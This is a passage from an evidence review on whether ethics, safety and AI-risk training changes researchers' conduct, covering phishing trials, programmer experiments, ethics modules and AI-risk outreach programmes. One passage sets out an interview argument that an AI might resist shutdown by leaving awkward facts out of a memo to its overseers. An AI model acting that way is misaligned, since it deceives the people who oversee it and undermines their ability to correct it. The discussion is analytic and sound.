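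A rule can also affect people differently. In a randomised trial in the Cochrane review, graduate students considered a case in which a professor takes first authorship of work from a student's dissertation. Some saw an authorship policy beforehand. Men who saw the policy rated themselves more likely to report the professor than men who did not (2.80 against 1.89 on a seven-point scale), but women who saw it rated themselves less likely to (1.94 against 2.79). An evaluator who looked only at the overall average could have concluded that the policy had no effect. The trial measured intention (level 3a), and subgroup differences often fail to reappear in later studies.

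People may improve only the behaviour that someone is checking. In a British study from the same review, students received feedback from text-matching software before they handed in their essays. Poor paraphrasing appeared in 9% of their submissions, compared with 28% of those from earlier students who hadn't had the feedback. But missing citations appeared in 59%, up from 32%. Students may have corrected whatever the software highlighted and neglected the rest. Similarly, if an organisation counts only requests for review, researchers could learn to send short, uninformative ones.

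*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (Bruton, Brown and colleagues, 2019) tested a much smaller intervention. Questionable research practices, such as leaving out some of the measures a study collected, fall short of fraud but damage the scientific record. The researchers emailed about 2,800 scientists, and 201 took part. Half, chosen at random, spent three to five minutes writing about how they model integrity in their own work and how this fits their core ethical standards. The others wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Both groups then rated 15 questionable practices on seven-point scales.

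The idea was that people who had just described themselves as honest would want to stay consistent. But those who had written about their own integrity rated the practices about as defensible as the others did (3.01 against 2.94) and were, if anything, slightly more willing to use them (2.83 against 2.63). They also agreed more with rationalisations for using them (2.71 against 2.34). Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as this last one about 7% of the time, so it is only weak evidence of harm, although Bruton and colleagues treat it as the intervention's most noticeable effect.

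They suggest that the task may have reassured people of their own goodness. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to feel freer to cut corners after behaving well or remembering having done so. Both groups in the trial wrote about ethics, so it can't show whether either task was better or worse than writing nothing. The trial also measured attitudes and stated willingness, not conduct.

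The evidence of harm isn't strong enough to rule out training, but it does justify a few easy precautions. Organisers can skip exercises in which participants describe how responsible they already are, and they can present asking for help as something competent researchers do. Evaluators can then check whether participants become less willing to ask for help.

### Safety training changes what workers do

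Researchers have studied conduct after hazard training far more often in workplaces with hazards such as machinery, chemicals and falls than in machine learning. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups or periods without full random assignment. The review covered knowledge, how safely people worked, and accidents, illnesses and injuries.

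*Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* reports that Burke and colleagues sorted training into three levels of engagement. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, feedback and interactive computer lessons were in the middle, and practising the task after a demonstration was the most engaging. More engaging training was associated with larger gains in knowledge and reductions in accidents and ill health. Results for how safely people worked were mixed but tended in the same direction. Overall, Burke and colleagues estimated that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging.

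In *The Dread Factor* (2011), Burke and other colleagues found that engaging training worked considerably better than less engaging training when the hazard was severe, but the two worked about equally well when it was mild. This may be because people practice harder when they can picture a serious injury.

Research quality is a problem here too. *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies* describes a systematic review that followed up the 95 studies and found at most six of fair or good quality for any one outcome. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training*, considered only randomised trials and found strong evidence that training improves workers' safety behaviour, but not enough to say that it reduces injuries or illness.

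This is the best evidence that hazard training can change behaviour. But even in workplaces, where people record injuries, the trials could not show that changes in behaviour reduced harm.

### Phishing training barely changed who clicked

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a training page to anyone who clicks. This makes phishing unusually easy to study, because the employer can observe the same behaviour in thousands of people who don't know when a test is coming.

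*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. The health system randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a page of general advice, a general question-and-answer exercise, or a version of either that explained the email they had just fallen for.

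Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12.0% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After allowing for other factors, such as which email people received, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (an odds ratio of 0.905). This is an effect of roughly 0.06 standard deviations (the logarithm of the odds ratio multiplied by 0.55). Pooled effects of ethics courses on tests of judgement are several times larger.

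The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. Without a control group, an employer that sent emails that were easier to recognize as phishing later in the year would have credited the training with a large drop in clicks. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

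One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. That could be a selection effect, because conscientious people may both finish exercises and read emails carefully. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, since people who finished a page of plain advice showed no such benefit. Each additional page of advice people completed went with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

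Employees also had to take a longer annual security course with videos and quizzes. How recently they had taken it made no clear difference to whether they clicked. This comparison wasn't randomised and was mostly between people who had taken the course at different times, so it can't show how they would have behaved without it.

An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that training pages like these did not make people more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study in which Lain and colleagues found a small benefit from training. But emails that only warned people about the consequences of another click worked just as well, so much of the benefit may have come from the reminder.

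Earlier laboratory studies were far more encouraging. The researchers trained volunteers, for 15 minutes in one study, and often tested them with quizzes or role-play exercises. Most evaluations of ethics training are more like those studies than like the trial at UC San Diego Health.

A half-day session would at least avoid the problem of people spending only ten seconds on the training. The phishing trials are therefore weak evidence against a course that people sit through and practise in, but better evidence against sending researchers a web page about misuse and expecting them to read it.

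### Machine learning is the harder setting on most counts

The table compares typical situations. An individual project may differ, especially in how quickly a problem comes to light.

| | Factory or building site | Staff inbox | Release of a model or dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the hazard occurs | Often every day | Once a month in the trial, plus any real attacks | Perhaps a few times a year for each researcher |
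| How clear the right action is | Usually clear, such as wearing a harness | Clear once someone recognises the email | Often open to dispute |
| How soon feedback comes | At once for a near miss, but after years for some illnesses | At once in a test | After weeks or years, or never |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the worker and colleagues | Mainly the employer, its staff and its patients | Mainly strangers |

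Releases are infrequent, which is a reason not to rely on a single course. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit of a phishing lesson disappeared after a month, and others in which quiz scores returned to their starting level within four or five months. Mara could easily go longer than that between releases. But people open an email in seconds, in the middle of other work, while a release takes days or weeks to prepare, which leaves time for a reminder. A reminder may be more useful than a longer course.

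The right action is also less clear in machine learning, but an organisation can do something about that. Nobody can give Mara a rule that settles, for every voice model, whether to publish the weights. The organisation can require her to ask for a review before she publishes any, which is about as clear as requiring someone to wear a harness. The training then has to teach only one definite action, and Mara gets help with the difficult judgement during the review.

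Slow feedback makes it harder to learn from experience. If a scammer uses Mara's model, the victim will probably never find out which model it was, and Mara may never hear of the fraud. She could release ten models, hear of no harm, and conclude that all of them were safe. But the phishing trial suggests that the disadvantage of slow feedback is easy to overrate, because employees there got feedback the moment they clicked and still did little better than the control group. A reviewer who replies within a few days can at least show researchers that asking was worthwhile.

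The last comparison is the most worrying. Workers who ignore safety training may lose a hand, so they have a strong personal reason to use what they learn. Mara risks little if someone misuses her model, and she may lose a publication or a job if she delays it. The phishing trial is closer to her situation because much of the harm from a breach falls on the employer and its patients. It also found the smaller effect, but the two kinds of training differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap only to who bears the harm.

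Making the people at risk more vivid might help. In Bruton and colleagues' trial, participants in the comparison group who wrote about harm to other individuals, such as patients, were less willing to use questionable practices than the rest of that group (2.21 against 2.89 on the seven-point scale). But they chose what to write about, so they may have been more careful to begin with, and the same pattern did not appear among those who wrote about their own integrity. An organisation can narrow the gap between learning and conduct more dependably by making sure that researchers who delay a release for a review aren't penalised for it.

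## Compare codes, reminders and technical guidance in experiments on programmers

Experiments on programmers are closer to hazard awareness training than trials of plagiarism lessons or phishing pages are, but there are few of them, and most measured attitudes or answers to written cases. The main exception measured the programs that machine learning engineers wrote. Giving the engineers better data helped more than a reminder about bias or technical guidance did. The reminder made their programs more accurate, but mostly not by reducing their bias. The guidance helped the engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it.

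### Better data did more than a reminder

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of details found in a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. About 80% of the engineers were in a university machine learning bootcamp and did the task as graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31% had already worked as software engineers for household-name companies. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years of experience.

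The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Data the engineers received | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for the other groups |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly through less variance |
| Biased | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it and did worse than engineers given only the reminder |
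| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |

In the trial's public registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a convenience sample of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Suppose women with high scores make up 25% of the population but only 10% of the sample. A program trained on that sample will tend to underpredict women's scores. One standard correction is to give more weight to the people the sample under-represents, so each high-scoring woman would count 2.5 times (25 ÷ 10).

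The finding about the reminder depends on the difference between bias and variance. Bias here means that predictions for a group are too high or too low on average, and variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Leaving aside differences between people that no program could predict, the two add up to the usual measure of inaccuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If predictions for women are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes engineers check their work more carefully and the standard deviation drops to 15, the error falls by 35%, to 10² + 15² = 325. But the program still underrates women by 10 points on average, so an employer using it would treat them just as unfairly.

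These invented numbers show how an evaluator could draw the wrong conclusion from a real improvement. The registration listed accuracy as the main outcome and the planned measure for comparing bias. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020), a paper on a related experiment, describes simple reminders as among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the gain came mainly from lower variance.

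The result for technical guidance may partly be a selection effect, because the engineers who understood the paper may have been better programmers. In the registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua expected that some engineers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

Correct weighting lowers bias but can raise variance. In the example above, it makes a sample of 1,000 people about as informative as an evenly weighted sample of 800, because a few records count for so much.

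Engineers with representative data also spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards, which the researchers varied at random too. About a third of the benefit of better data came through this extra effort. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an hour of work achieves more when the data are good. Their four-page summary describes the other results in words and leaves the effect sizes to a longer manuscript, so it is little help in judging how effective a reminder is.

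The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. This is a reason not to rely on selecting engineers by these traits to reduce bias. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. If two sets of errors have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + r) ÷ 2 times the original. Averaging therefore removes half the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but only a tenth when r is 0.8. A second reviewer may likewise be most useful when they tend to miss different things from the first, although the researchers didn't test this.

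On the scale of outcomes, this experiment falls between skill (level 2b) and actual practice (level 3b). The engineers wrote working programs, which is much better evidence than an opinion about fairness. But the researchers set the task, and the engineers knew that someone would grade their work.

### A code of ethics made no visible difference

Many organisations begin with a code of conduct because it is cheap and quick to introduce. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

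Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 written dilemmas, many of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. Topics included collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers.

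The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. This remained true when they left out two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. The study measured participants' intentions (level 3a).

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it (38%). With groups this small, the result is compatible with the code lowering that share by up to 13 points or raising it by up to 24. A large improvement on this dilemma is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

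Two features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. First, the comparison group also received an ethical message, so the experiment compares a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics and provides little evidence about the effect of a code compared with no message. Second, some dilemmas left little room for improvement. When asked whether to take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at work, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay late.

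Still, the result gives little reason to expect that handing researchers a code will guide them. It fits the finding by Katsarov and colleagues that people learned more from courses when they applied guidelines than when they only heard about them.

### News stories might help, but nobody tested them as training

McNamara and colleagues also asked participants whether any dilemma reminded them of a news story. Nineteen students mentioned the emissions scandal, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 said they would. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.013).

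This is a correlation from a small sample, and it has several possible explanations. Remembering the scandal may have made the consequences easier to imagine. Students who follow such news may already have been more careful. Or they may have recognised the story and worked out which answer the researchers would approve of. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern holds for professionals. It also seems unlikely that only one of 105 American developers had heard of it, which suggests that the question recorded who chose to mention the story rather than who knew about it.

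The researchers suggest helping developers connect their own decisions to well-known cases. When Mara prepares to upload her voice model, for example, her group might show her the report of scammers imitating a sheriff. A proper test would show the report to a randomly chosen half of the researchers, then compare what the two halves released.

Some software tries to do this during ordinary work. Farsight, a tool from 2024, reads the instructions that a developer is writing for a language model, shows news about related incidents, and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. In a user study, developers were better at identifying harms on their own after using it, which is a recognition outcome (level 2b). The timing is promising because developers see this information while they can still change their work.

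The wording of a warning also matters. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz ran two online experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants read business cases and said whether a company should adopt an AI system for hiring or lending. In the first experiment, one group also read an article arguing that bias in AI is inescapable. Another read one arguing that algorithms may be less biased than the people they replace, and a third read neither article.

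The first article lowered recommendations to adopt the system by 0.28 standard deviations, and the second raised them by 0.19. In these cases the system had smaller gaps between groups than the existing process, so the first, gloomier article pushed people towards the more unequal option. It also led them to expect more lawsuits and, in some analyses, made them less interested in checking how the existing process performed.

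These were stated recommendations (level 3a) from managers, who may react differently from researchers. Even so, a course that presents misuse as unavoidable could lead people to drop useful projects, or to decide that precautions are pointless. Trainers can ask participants to compare each option with what would happen otherwise. Mara, for example, would find out what existing voice tools can do before deciding how much harm her release would add.

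In the second experiment, participants read an expert's opinion, either in plain words or with the same points repeated in mathematical notation. The version with notation also came from a physicist instead of a sociologist and looked more like a scientific paper. It lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the opinion was against the system, and raised them by 0.27 when it was in favour. A training briefing full of equations may therefore persuade researchers without improving their judgement.

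### Ethics modules shift attitudes a little

Universities often add one or two ethics sessions to an existing programming course. Most evaluations of these sessions ask students what they thought of them, which measures reaction (level 1). After Harvard's pilot, for example, more than 80% of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting (*Embedded EthiCS*, 2018).

Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, studied ethics teaching at Northeastern University. In autumn 2021, philosophers taught modules in five computing courses, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. Each module took one or two 100-minute sessions. In the artificial intelligence course, students identified who self-driving cars might affect and how bias could enter decision-making tools. They then chose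 an application and described, among other things, the worst outcomes if many people used it.

The researchers surveyed students before and after the modules, asking them to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. They analysed 189 matched pairs of answers, from about 44% of those enrolled. The study had no control group.

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
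| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from other fields to address moral concerns | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement served as a check, because the module couldn't change what students had wanted before university. Their average answer still rose by 0.08, the same amount as agreement that designers should consider moral implications. After allowing for this drift, Kopec and colleagues still found significant changes on the first and third statements. Many students already held the desired views, which left little room for improvement on the other statements.

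Students also agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and more motivated to address them (4.03). They were slightly less sure that they would be better able to find help (3.88). They mostly disagreed that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't agreeing with everything, but they might still have overestimated what the module did for them. All these outcomes are attitudes or self-assessments (level 2a), and Kopec and colleagues say they would have to follow students into work to learn more.

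The gains may also fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Horton and colleagues on students' interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical problems. One module raised the scores, but more modules in the same semester did not increase confidence further. Scores dropped between semesters, and a later module restored them to the earlier level. If researchers respond the same way, a short session before each major release would be a better use of time than several sessions in one month.

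In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several AI participants with different ethical outlooks discuss a case with a group of students while another AI moderates. They tested it with 45 science and engineering undergraduates, looking at learning outcomes and the experience of using it. Such a system could make discussion practice cheaper, but the study did not examine whether it changed the students' conduct.

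*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a compulsory introductory programming course. Students received one of four versions of a lab on using AI ethically for learning, and brief instruction improved the way they asked AI for help. The lab wasn't about hazards, but the trial's random assignment and its follow-up test about six weeks later are worth copying.

Students took the first tests at home and could use AI chatbots, but they took the last one on paper in a supervised exam. A knowledge test that researchers complete at their desks may now measure a chatbot's answers instead of their own knowledge. Supervised tests and records of what people did avoid this problem.

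### Students who had studied ethics still ranked it last

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job search, where decisions matter to the person making them. Nearly all came from programmes with compulsory ethics teaching, either as a separate course or within other courses.

Participants ranked pay as the most important of six considerations (average rank 2.31) and ethical concerns as the least important (5.01). Most (65%) had applied to at least one of five large technology companies. The researchers then showed people examples of a company they had applied to doing something they had said concerned them. Only 55% of these people explicitly said they were now less likely to apply there.

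Many gave reasons that someone deciding whether to release a model would recognize. Some said that someone else would do the work if they refused, or that preventing harm was up to managers or lawmakers. Others needed the money or wanted a famous name on their résumé. About a fifth of those who said the information wouldn't change their decision put pay and prestige above their ethical concerns.

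This survey is unusual because it asked about past applications, which are self-reported conduct (level 3b). It still can't show that ethics teaching failed, because it had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, and the students who were taught might otherwise have cared even less. Applying to a large company is also an ambiguous sign of someone's ethics, because a student who wants to work on preventing misuse might apply to the same company as one who never thinks about misuse.

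Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought the field felt that way. These answers don't show that students misjudged their peers, because participants chose the single answer that best represented the field, and strong concern isn't the typical view if only 22% hold it. To find out whether researchers misjudge one another, a survey should ask them to estimate the percentage who hold each view.

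### One doctoral programme had students assess their own research

A longer programme can give people repeated practice on work they care about. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes the ethics training at a four-year doctoral centre for health data science at the University of Oxford. Students take courses on data protection law, current ethical issues and responsible research. The course on current ethical issues covers misuse, bias and the environmental impact of computing.

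They then have to apply what they have learned. In the first year, students complete two group data challenges and two individual projects, and present an assessment of the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year, they present an ethical impact assessment of their planned doctoral research to their supervisors and the rest of the class. They are expected to consider possible harms and how to reduce them.

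This design has some advantages over a single workshop. Students practise several times on their own projects, and the most important assessment comes while they can still change their plans. Supervisors also hear that assessment, which could make it easier for a student to raise a concern later, because a supervisor who has already discussed misuse in front of the class may find the concern harder to dismiss.

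The evidence that the programme works consists of reflections by two second-year students. One describes how easily a researcher could expose participants' data by leaving login details in public code. The other concludes that many ethical problems have no best solution, but that researchers can rule out some options and ask others for advice. Both reflections are thoughtful, but they come from the paper's first two authors, and they measure attitudes and understanding (levels 2a and 2b) without a baseline.

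The programme's effect on conduct remains untested. Yuan and colleagues say "we will have to wait and see" whether students become ethically responsible researchers. The centre's assessments could have supplied some evidence, because comparing a student's first plan with the final project would show whether anything changed after the presentation. But a change might be due to the supervisor's advice rather than the earlier courses.

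### Researchers need a fix they can use

Engineers who received Cowgill and colleagues' reminder knew that bias was possible, but they still had to find out how it affected their data and choose a correction that worked. The technical guidance included a method, but engineers had to understand it, decide it was worth the effort and implement it. Engineers given representative data could skip most of these steps.

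A good workshop could leave the same gap in Mara's group. She may know that scammers clone voices and agree that she should add a hidden mark to her model's output, but she still needs a mark that can be detected after a telephone call, a way to check that it works, and time to add it. An AI agent may now be able to write much of the code, which would make this easier than it was for the engineers in 2019. But Mara still has to ask for the right safeguard and recognise when the agent has added one that doesn't work.

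An organisation can do some of this work in advance. It could maintain a tested marking tool, a standard form for giving vetted groups access, and an upload page that keeps new models private until someone approves their release. These would be the nearest equivalents of better data, because they would give researchers a safer starting point that they didn't have to design. If training includes technical guidance, participants should use it on a real project during the session, with someone there to help, because handing out a paper is unlikely to be enough.

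Findings about bias apply only partly to misuse. The engineers' programs made predictions for a representative group of people, so correcting the bias could earn them a better grade or a bigger bonus. Mara has no such reward for making fraud harder. The experiment therefore tested guidance under favourable conditions, and most engineers still didn't follow it. Guidance on misuse may need stronger support from the organisation.

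Bias is also easier to measure than misuse. Cowgill and colleagues could compare every prediction with a real test score, and see whether the prediction changed when they altered only a candidate's gender. Mara has no list of future scammers to test her model against. A biased dataset also doesn't adapt to attempts to correct it, whereas people who want to misuse a model can adapt to its safeguards, for example by removing one from weights they have downloaded.

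Improving a release overall is different from reducing its potential for misuse, though, just as accuracy is different from bias. After a reminder, Mara might write clearer documentation, fix bugs and test her model on more accents. A reviewer scoring the release for overall responsibility would probably notice these improvements. The model could still copy a stranger's voice from ten seconds of audio, so an evaluator needs to check that risk separately.

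## Judge conversations and courses about AI risk

Some machine learning researchers say that a conversation about AI risk led them to do something new at work, and courses and fellowships report that many of their graduates now work on AI safety. But none of these programmes appears to have published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, so nobody knows how many would have done the same anyway. Most of the reported outcomes are changes of career or research topic, and a researcher can make either change without asking for a review before releasing a model.

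### One in seven reported a new action after an interview

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Random selection makes this group more typical of the field than most interview samples, but researchers could decline, and those with no patience for the subject probably did so more often.

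Gates conducted the interviews to study opinions, not to train anyone, but each one included two arguments about risk and a discussion of the participant's objections. That makes them similar to the structured conversations that count as hazard awareness training. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release that November, so researchers would probably learn less from a similar conversation today.

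The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked participants to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Such goals are hard to turn into mathematics that a system can optimise. The second argument was that these systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, even without a survival instinct. If the imaginary chief executive needs people's approval, and its plans keep failing because they shut it down, it can do better by leaving awkward facts out of the one-page memo they read. This idea is called instrumental convergence, a term that most respondents to Field's 2025 survey barely knew.

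On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 participants, mainly to ask permission to share their transcripts. The other 11 had already given permission. The email also included two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects, and 82 people replied.

| Question | Answered yes | Share of the 82 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 | 51% | 41–62% |
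| Did it cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 | 15% | 9–24% |

If the 15 people who didn't reply or didn't get the email had all done nothing new, the second figure would be 12%.

Nobody recorded what the 12 people did, and a yes could mean anything from starting a research project to raising the subject with a colleague. Some participants who answered no mentioned projects or decisions in optional comments, so they seem to have taken the question seriously. But the answers are self-reports of practice (level 3b), and they don't show whether anyone handled risky work differently.

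A lasting effect on beliefs is even harder to interpret, because the question didn't cover which way they had moved. Of the 47 people who had accepted the first argument during the interview, 21 reported a lasting effect, as did 21 of the other 35. Some of the second group may have accepted the argument later, but others may have just remembered an interesting argument they still thought was wrong.

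Stated interest was a poor predictor of action. Gates asked some participants during the interviews whether they would do research on AI alignment. None of the 11 who had sounded interested and later answered the follow-up reported a new action, compared with 7 of the 28 who had said no. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is another reason not to treat intentions (level 3a) as a substitute for behavior.

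Asking people whether the interview had changed their mind was more informative. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and none of the 19 who said no and answered the follow-up reported a new action. People may have wanted to be consistent, since they gave both answers to the same interviewer, and this could explain part of the correlation. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

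### Why the 15% needs a comparison group

To answer the follow-up question, participants had to judge what had caused their own actions, which is difficult. Researchers often take up new topics anyway, and AI was in the news that spring. Two striking systems, the image generator DALL·E 2 and Google's language model PaLM, appeared in April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up. Someone who started to worry in May might have credited the interview, the new models or both. Participants were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, so they may have said the conversation mattered to be friendly.

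Suppose Gates had randomly chosen another 82 researchers, left them uninterviewed, and asked both groups in July whether they had done anything new at work because of risks from AI. If 15% of the interviewed group and 10% of the uninterviewed group said yes, the interview would have added about 5 percentage points. If only 1% of the uninterviewed group said yes, the interview would have added about 14. The interval of 9–24% doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it only allows for chance in who took part. Even 9% would be a respectable result for one conversation of under an hour, if the conversation was the cause.

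### Technical arguments went down better than philosophical ones

Researchers were divided about both of Gates's arguments. Of the 95 who gave an opinion on the first, 55 (58%) called it valid, as did 55 of 91 (60%) for the second. These figures are on the high side because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point in the conversation. At least 18 of those people also called the first argument invalid, and at least 15 did so with the second.

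Those who objected often thought that ordinary development would solve the problem, testing would catch it, designers would give the system better goals, or people would supervise it. Another 17 participants said they were more worried about misuse, though some of them may have accepted the arguments. A course about voice fraud might therefore reach some researchers who would resist a course about AI escaping human control.

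In a small pilot study later in 2022, Gates and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns paid 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences to read several introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. Participants preferred technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for other machine learning researchers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did best, while longer and more philosophical cases for concern did worst. These ratings measure reactions and attitudes (levels 1 and 2a). They are useful for choosing what participants read before a session, but they don't show that the reading will change what anyone does. In Field's later experiment, a five-minute reading hardly changed anyone's views.

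The interviews also give some idea of what people need after they accept an argument. Gates asked 55 participants about working on alignment, and 13 were possibly interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first have to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said that the problem belonged to somebody else, or that they would want to see examples in existing systems. Mara might react the same way to a talk about fraud that didn't include a safeguard she could use.

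### Arkose's participants answered before they had time to act

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held individual video or telephone calls with experienced machine learning professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 of them, for 37 minutes on average, and 96% had only one call. The caller introduced catastrophic risks from AI, related safety research to the person's field, and suggested jobs, funding or people to talk to. More than a third of participants (114) also set goals and agreed to a later check on their progress.

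Arkose's best-known result is that 78% of respondents said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback, so the people who reported this make up about 41% of everyone who had a call (0.52 × 0.78). They answered immediately after the call, and an earlier Arkose report describes the question as asking how much people thought the call would change their involvement, so the answers were forecasts. Of the 86 people who had replied by the time of that report, 62% expected the call to speed up their involvement by up to three months and 14% by three to twelve months. Only 3.5% expected a significant change of direction.

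Arkose sent a separate form six months after each call, but it provides much less evidence. In a funding application after 223 calls, Arkose reported only 12 replies, though some of the calls were too recent for the form. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the share of participants who had done new research could be anywhere from 9% to 53%, and people with good news were probably more likely to reply.

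Arkose's results are hard to apply to a whole department because of how it found participants. It emailed 200 to 500 researchers a week, choosing those who seemed most likely to benefit, and 2.3% responded. These emails led to 179 of the 311 calls. Arkose estimated that 46% of the people recruited this way had no previous knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had only heard vague arguments. The remaining participants had applied themselves or came from other programmes, and tended to know more already. Arkose therefore reached outsiders, which few programmes manage, but only the small minority who accept an invitation to talk about catastrophic risk. An organisation that made such a call compulsory for its staff should expect a weaker response.

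Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little explanation, although it wrote in its last appeal that several had called it close to their standard. The closure is little evidence of whether the calls worked. But at roughly $1,000 a call, a funder could reasonably have wanted more than 12 replies about what people did next. Arkose could have collected much of that information without a survey, by looking up participants' later papers and jobs. It could also have done the same for a random sample of the researchers who never answered its emails. They would have been an imperfect comparison, since they had shown no interest, but would have given some idea of how many people in the field were moving towards safety work anyway.

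### Courses count graduates' jobs but not rejected applicants' jobs

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI risk, has published an unusually detailed account of one early course. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers the 342 of 450 applicants who received offers. BlueDot estimated from their applications that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later it looked everyone up online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 (37%) were working on it more or less full-time.

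That is an increase of 105 people, but BlueDot Impact doesn't claim to have caused all of it. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work on AI safety and had some plan for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. These 20 make up about 6% of the people who received offers. At £440 a student, the course cost roughly £7,500 for each of the 20, ignoring any help it gave the other 85.

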